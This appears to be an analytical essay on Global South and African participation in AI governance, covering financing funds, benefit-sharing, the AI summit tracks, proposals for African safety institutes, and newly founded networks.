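*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a later white paper, gives a more practical answer by proposing a way to fund data, algorithms and computing power in low- and lower-middle-income countries. It has twelve authors, and Adan is one of the two main ones. The money would come in stages, so a country could start before it was ready for everything. Grants and government loans would pay for the foundations, which rarely make a profit, and private investors would play a bigger part once there was something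 to sell.

Imagine a country that wants speech recognition in its own languages for use in clinics. Its application would go through four steps:

1. The country's team writes an investment case that covers data, algorithms and computing power, with a budget, measures of progress and a link to national priorities. Here it might ask for money to record speakers, train researchers' first models and rent computers.
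2. A board and independent experts review the proposal. They check its technical quality and ethics, and whether a narrow interest, such as a single supplier, could capture the project.
3. If they approve it, the country receives a first round of money, usually for 12 months. It begins the recordings and measures how well existing software understands its speakers, so that there is a baseline for later comparison.
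4. The reviewers look at the results, revise the measures where necessary and release more money. If rural speakers proved harder to reach than expected, for example, they could change the target instead of ending the project.

No contributor to the fund could hold more than 20% of the votes, which should stop one donor from dictating terms. The fund would also keep enough cash to cover a year of planned spending. The voting cap makes the fund more equal than the Network, where the UK and the US would probably have permanent places. The difference makes some sense, because a badly spent grant is less dangerous than a leaked evaluation method.

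Velasco and colleagues drew these rules from nine existing funds, including the vaccine fund Gavi and the Green Climate Fund. They call their design preliminary and based on analogy, since funding for AI in poorer countries is too new for anyone to know which methods work. The Global Fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General proposed in 2025 could adopt it.

The fund would still not solve the voting problem, since a country could complete all four steps and remain an associate member of the Network. Velasco and colleagues also leave skilled people and governance outside the financing framework, although they treat both as essential. A safety institute needs both more than it needs a data centre.

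### Can access spread without the dangers?

How much benefit-sharing conflicts with non-proliferation depends on what countries share. Sharing money conflicts least, because a share of AI companies' profits doesn't give anyone a dangerous system. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes money as the most flexible form for recipients. But a profit-sharing scheme would be hard to set up, and might leave recipients with no part in developing AI. Sharing the resources that go into AI is harder to control, since the same computers can train a medical model or a harmful one. GovAI adds that redistributing key resources could slow progress at the frontier.

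Structured access comes closest to serving both aims. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a dangerous request and suspend an account. But this control also makes the recipient dependent on the developer. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits reach other countries. A health ministry that relies on a foreign model could lose access to it over a dispute that doesn't involve its own government.

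Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid that dependence. But a developer can't recall one after release, and users can remove its safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommended that signatories at the Delhi summit commit to open-weight models, along with responsible licences and datasets that represent more cultures. The post names no author, so the recommendation is the Initiative's and not Adan's, though it came out of a workshop whose participants also contributed to a white paper on benefit-sharing. The post gives priority to models that need few resources, for uses such as farming and health. For these models, wide access and non-proliferation are mostly compatible, because a model can transcribe a patient's speech without being able to explain how to make a pathogen.

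At the frontier, somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share, and at present the states and companies that own the technology have most of the expertise to decide. They may be right about the danger, but they also profit from keeping competitors out. A country they refuse would have good reason to want its own evaluators to check whether the danger was real. This is a better argument for bringing Global South states into safety testing than several in the 2024 commentary, and it connects Adan's work on the Network with her work on access.

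### Summits with two tracks

Adan also co-authored a plan that would give African states rather little. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposes a permanent structure for the summits. She is one of 21 secondary co-authors among the memo's 30 authors, and it includes a warning that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation, so it is weak evidence of her own views.

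The memo proposes dividing each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of leading countries would discuss the governance of advanced AI, with the major AI companies taking part, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, many more countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The 16 suggested members of Track 1 include China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no African or Latin American state. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the African signatories at Bletchley, would move to Track 2.

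Track 1 members would also set their own agenda, and their steering committee could propose countries for Track 2. Only Track 1 members could choose the hosts or bid to host. The memo recommends that hosting rotate between regions, with the Track 1 countries in each region competing for it, but under the suggested list of members, no African country could bid.

Velasco and colleagues want Global South perspectives in the series, and they say its results should address those countries' needs. They keep Track 1 small because they think a small group is more likely to reach agreements, and because poorer countries already have a place in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. The efficiency argument is fair, but this division reserves safety for the powerful and gives everyone else a discussion of opportunities. Eight months later, Wiaterek and colleagues, with Adan as the last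 of three authors, criticised much the same division, writing that the move from safety at Bletchley to innovation at Paris had reinforced a false choice between the two.

The organisers have not followed the hosting rule. India, the 2026 host, was on the suggested list, but Switzerland was not, and the next summit will be in Geneva in 2027, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. Membership also remains an issue. Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, reported that a key question at Delhi was who holds the power to shape AI's future.

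### A part in the scientific assessments

The memo and the Network commentary also differ on who would discuss the science. Velasco and colleagues recommend that the core group meet between the annual summits to review technical progress and an interim report on the state of the science, though they acknowledge that this could create a two-tier system. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest connecting the Network to the planned UN scientific panel and to what became the International AI Safety Report. The Network would contribute speed and technical expertise, and the UN legitimacy and a wider membership. Their proposal is better for most African states, because the UN panel now has eight African members while the Network has one African government.

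The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative went further in its unsigned post and asked the Delhi summit to commission a review led by the Global Majority. It would resemble the International AI Safety Report but start from local concerns, and would cover useful applications as well as harms. The post's examples of neglected harms are disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work. These harms depend largely on how companies and governments use AI, so the review could collect evidence that tests of a model miss. It would help less in deciding whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

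## How does her position compare with other African and Global South proposals?

Many of the people whose proposals differ from Adan's have also written with her. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much broader programme than her own papers do, yet she is the 20th of its 25 authors. Because the paper has so many authors, her name on it is weak evidence that she agrees with all of it.

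Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams work at the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa. They and their co-authors take AI safety to include ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms from frontier AI, as well as technical, security and existential ones. They use the three risk categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as when fraudsters in Ghana impersonate a relative to steal mobile money. Malfunction means that a system fails at its job, as when a power cut takes a diagnostic tool offline. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI, and include the loss of call-centre jobs and the dumping of old hardware in Accra.

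The categories are standard, but jobs and the environment unusually get some of the longest discussions, while loss of control gets a few lines. Loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but those lines are mainly about armed groups hijacking military technology.

Some of Segun and colleagues' examples of manipulated public opinion didn't need AI, such as rumours about COVID-19 and attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They also write that AI-altered audio worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, but the BBC article they cite is about misinformation over academic qualifications. Their example from Ghana is better, because OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence the presidential election there.

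### How many African states are working on safety?

The paper's best-known figure is that only 26.8% of "states measured" showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. That is 11 of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center runs.

The test was generous in that a country passed with evidence of any one of a government framework, a government action or work by a non-state group, so a charity's project could be enough even if the government had done nothing. Only Kenya had all three. But the researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed the African Union's continental AI strategy and South Africa's draft policy framework, both from 2024. The figure is therefore a reasonable baseline for the time of the Bletchley summit but a poor guide to 2026. According to the Global Center on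 AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the index's second edition, with more than 100,000 data points, was scheduled for July 2026.

### Which harms count as safety?

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that most international work measures model risk and neglects deployment risk. Model risk is the danger from what a system can do, such as helping with a biological attack or deceiving its testers. Deployment risk is the harm from where and how people use the system. A model can pass every frontier test and still do serious damage in a clinic or welfare office that the testers never considered.

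Orembo thinks that common safety measures also assume a "safe background". A transparency report is useful if journalists can publicise its findings, a regulator can investigate and a court can order a remedy, but it may change nothing where those institutions are weak. Her examples of harm are credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that people can't realistically refuse, automated welfare decisions without an appeal, and medical translation in a language nobody tested. She calls such harm slow violence. Ireri and colleagues' criteria for severe harm would exclude most of it.

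Narrow safety tests can miss dangerous translation errors. In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), a record of a session at the Delhi summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explains that a phrase meaning a pregnant woman's waters have broken can translate literally as "thrown away water". A frontier evaluator may correctly find that a model won't help anyone make a pathogen, but the same model could miss an emergency when a patient at a clinic describes her labour in her own language.

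Better language tests could catch that mistake before a ministry buys the model, but they wouldn't help someone who can't appeal a welfare decision. That person needs a legal right to appeal and an official with the power to reverse the decision. Orembo's examples therefore support other remedies as well as African evaluators. Several of the harms could also occur without frontier AI, since a bank can exclude informal workers with a very simple statistical model.

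Others share her view that the agenda is too narrow. In a May 2026 submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG Delhi) and the Global Network Initiative asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They want countries to share methods for reporting incidents, auditing systems and assessing effects on human rights, with attention to the people who label training data. The African Union's strategy also takes a broad view. According to Okolo and Raji, it divides risks into environmental harms, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values.

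But some African researchers are very worried about biological weapons. At a September 2025 webinar on the African Agenda paper, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI described an AI agent that he had prompted, without safety guardrails, to design toxic substances. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports his warning that someone could release such an agent before anyone was prepared for it. Designing a toxin on a computer is much easier than making and spreading one, so his example is limited evidence of an imminent attack, but it is a reason not to treat frontier risks as a purely Northern concern. Scott Timcke, a co-author of the African Agenda paper, said at the same event that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some," arguing for a broad definition of AI safety.

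Adan has used both a narrow and a broad idea of safety. In their 2024 commentary on the Network, Adan and colleagues suggest that the Network choose topics that are urgent for AI safety, suit the institutes' skills and benefit from collaboration. One example is agreeing on standards for companies' safety frameworks. Most labour policy would fall to other forums because it fits these criteria poorly. In a September 2025 article, Wiaterek and colleagues, including Adan as third author, count bias and job disruption as safety problems.

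These positions are compatible if the first is about what one technical body should do and the second is about what governments should worry about. A laboratory can test models for cyberattack risks while a labour ministry prepares for job losses. Because Orembo herself calls the frontier risks legitimate, much of the dispute is about which institutions should handle which risks.

This division of work fails if nobody does the other half. Governments have spent years building institutes to test for model risk, while the bodies that would investigate deployment harms are often short of staff and money. Both kinds of work also need the same scarce experts. Stephanie Kasaon, who worked on the Network's Kiswahili tests, also co-wrote the African Agenda paper, and she can't study welfare software during a week she spends testing a model for the Network. Orembo has the stronger argument here, at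 least for countries where ordinary systems are already doing damage. A narrow remit would be a poor choice for Africa's only safety institute, though it is fine for the Network.

### Where should the institution be?

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute with a broad remit as one part of a five-point plan. The other parts are a human rights approach to AI policy, public education, an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum. The institute would test models built in Africa, study risks in the region, advise governments, and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The paper doesn't give a budget or name a host.

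Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, had proposed a quicker start three months earlier. They wanted the new Africa AI Council to gather existing African experts in a temporary working group. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had initiated the Council, and a summit in Kigali had endorsed it in April 2025. The working group would agree on a common African position, represent the Council abroad and advise on a permanent task force. The task force would check whether models in use met its safety standards and help countries set up their own units. As those units matured, the task force would gradually become a forum for sharing what they had learned.

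Wiaterek and colleagues favor a regional body mainly because it could start sooner. National plans for AI governance can take 12 to 24 months or longer, and many countries lack the staff to begin. A few experts could start work under the Council almost at once. But the Council's agenda was not yet public, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to focus on innovation and avoid heavy regulation. A safety group inside such a body might struggle to delay a popular product. They ask for the group to be independent enough to work with others, but this would help only if the Council also listened to unwelcome advice.

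Orembo would put a regional institute under the African Union instead. She thinks it's unrealistic to build a sophisticated testing body in each of 54 countries. Okolo and Raji focus less on a single institute and propose several regional hubs across the Global Majority.

| Who proposes it | Body | Where | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segun and colleagues | African AI Safety Institute | Serves the continent, no host named | Test African-built models, study regional risks |
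| Wiaterek and colleagues | Working group, then a task force | Africa AI Council | Agree on a common position |
| Orembo | Regional safety institute | African Union | Pool experts, test imported systems |
| Okolo and Raji | Regional governance hubs | Cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta | Train policymakers, connect them to global forums |
| Adan and colleagues | Regional institutes as members | The Network | Represent several countries |

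The proposals are mostly compatible. An African institute could produce evidence locally and represent the continent in the Network, which is consistent with Adan's commentary. Wiaterek and colleagues also want African experts in the Network. They describe Africa as excluded from its discussions. That overstates the problem because Kenya was a founding member, although one country can't represent the whole continent.

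Adan and Orembo disagree about whether membership or local capacity should come first. Adan's tiered membership would let countries join before they had much capacity and learn by taking part. Orembo says that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence, and that a seat at existing tables isn't enough. This makes sense, because a delegate without local data can only comment on other people's tests. But Orembo also writes that countries outside the Network miss the chance to test foreign systems. She expects too much of membership, which wouldn't by itself give Kenya's neighbours a model to test.

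Kenya may be able to do both. It belongs to the Network, and its Communications Authority has a regulatory sandbox in which it supervises new AI applications. Orembo welcomes both steps but says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

The African Agenda plan's yearly forum would need more than an institute. It would bring together all 55 members of the African Union for at least ten years, publish an annual report on AI safety in Africa and negotiate with technology companies for better terms. The Union's 2024 strategy had already called for an annual safety conference, so the forum mainly adds the negotiating. Together, the 55 countries might get a large AI company to add safeguards for their languages, which a small country would struggle to do alone.

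The early-warning system is more troubling because governments could use it to find their critics. It would use AI to look for deepfakes and inflammatory stories on social media, messaging services and radio, in languages that most platforms monitor badly. That could save lives during an ethnic conflict. But Segun and colleagues also warn that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition, and they report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts. Their human rights approach is supposed to prevent abuse, but the plan doesn't say who would run the system or who could stop the authorities from misusing it.

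The target of testing in 25 languages is also modest. At the Delhi session, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50. The tests would presumably begin with the most widely spoken languages and leave out many speakers of the languages AI handles worst.

### Who controls the money and the access?

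In April 2025, Wiaterek and Snoeij warned that benefit-sharing could give the United States and China more power over poorer countries. They compare it to foreign aid, which rich states often use to win influence. Earlier attempts give some reason for pessimism, since poorer countries that supplied genetic resources for research in the Global North have usually received little of the benefit, including pandemic-related products. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries with enough bargaining power to demand fairer terms. India is their main example, because it was already OpenAI's second-largest market.

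India could ask for a lot, but it might ask mainly for itself. An Indian deal for cheap access to frontier models wouldn't automatically help Malawi, which has a much smaller market to offer.

Both later co-wrote the benefit-sharing framework with Adan, as did Okolo, so they evidently don't reject benefit-sharing. They are concerned about who sets the terms, which the framework's safety condition leaves open.

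Okolo and Raji trace this lack of control to much older inequalities. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and talented researchers often leave for better-paid work abroad. Okolo and Raji want Global Majority countries to set up their own funds, and suggest "AI development bonds" to help finance them. They also call for rotating leadership in international forums and for regional working groups with the power to make decisions. In their view, it isn't enough to invite countries to the sidelines of a meeting or ask them to sign an agreement others wrote.

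Bonds would give countries more independence than grants, but governments have to repay them. Repayment may be possible for a data centre that sells computing time. A safety institute has little to sell, so it would probably still need taxes or donors. The staged fund that Adan co-designed is more realistic on this point.

Some civil society groups would go further. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports that two coalitions, with 45 and 26 member organisations, said in a joint statement that AI innovation has strengthened "neocolonial structures of development". The coalitions blame a handful of American and Chinese companies, which they say control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, published a call for public computing modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a central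 hub supporting research centres in many countries. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance asks for a global fund for computing in the Global South, especially in fragile states. CCG Delhi and the Global Network Initiative want the UN to take forward its proposed Global Fund on AI, and suggest combining money from governments, other donors and pooled UN funds.

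Adan could support most of these. She and the two coalitions disagree over structured access, which her work counts among the options, because the coalitions see the company's control as much of the problem. A public facility would reduce dependence on companies, but its managers would still have to decide who could train a powerful model there. Public ownership would change who makes that decision and might change how fairly they make it, but the decision would not be much easier.

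### What has been built?

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town in November 2025. The university runs it with the Global Center. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund it through the AI4D research programme. Rachel Adams and Jonathan Shock, who lead the Hub, both helped write the African Agenda paper.

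According to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025), the Hub takes "safety" to mean technical ways of making AI reliable and "security" to mean defence against deliberate attacks. This is narrower than the African Agenda paper's definition, but the Hub's work in progress is broader than its own definitions. Its researchers are meeting community organisations to build a classification and registers of AI harms to women and girls. The African Agenda paper came out three months before the Hub opened, so it isn't one of the Hub's results.

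At the launch, Okolo praised the Hub as an alternative to waiting for outsiders to consider Africa's needs. But outsiders fund it, and both funders belong to governments that are members of the Network. An employee of the Canadian funder also co-wrote the African Agenda paper. The researchers chose gender harms as a major subject, which suggests they have a fair amount of freedom, but a budget cut in London or Ottawa could still threaten their work.

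The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which is separate from the Network of safety institutes, started at the Delhi summit in February 2026. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, it has fifteen member organisations, mostly civil society and research groups from Africa, India and Latin America. It planned five projects for its first year: multilingual tests, a classification of gender harms, advice for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods, and a study of AI in health information systems. The advice for governments could matter a great deal, because a health ministry can refuse to pay for a model that fails in its patients' language, even if the ministry has no power over the company that built the model.

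Its funding is less clear than the Hub's. Digital Watch reports that industry partners such as Microsoft made commitments at the launch on infrastructure and data sharing. At the same event, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, a founding institution, said that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate.

By May 2026 the Global South network had sent a submission to the UN Dialogue, asking for local safety infrastructure and for evaluation that doesn't depend on companies' own reports. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), a newsletter from the Indian research group that helped found the network, also announced a Global South AI Safety Report, due before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. The report will cover how people use AI across the Global South, the harms that follow and the gaps in existing safety frameworks. It would resemble the review that Adan's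 Oxford initiative asked the Delhi summit to commission, except that civil society groups are organising it themselves.

Neither the Hub nor the Global South network is a government body, so neither could take a national seat in the Network of safety institutes. Under Adan's tiers, the Hub could join as an observer, but it would have no vote on which harms to test.
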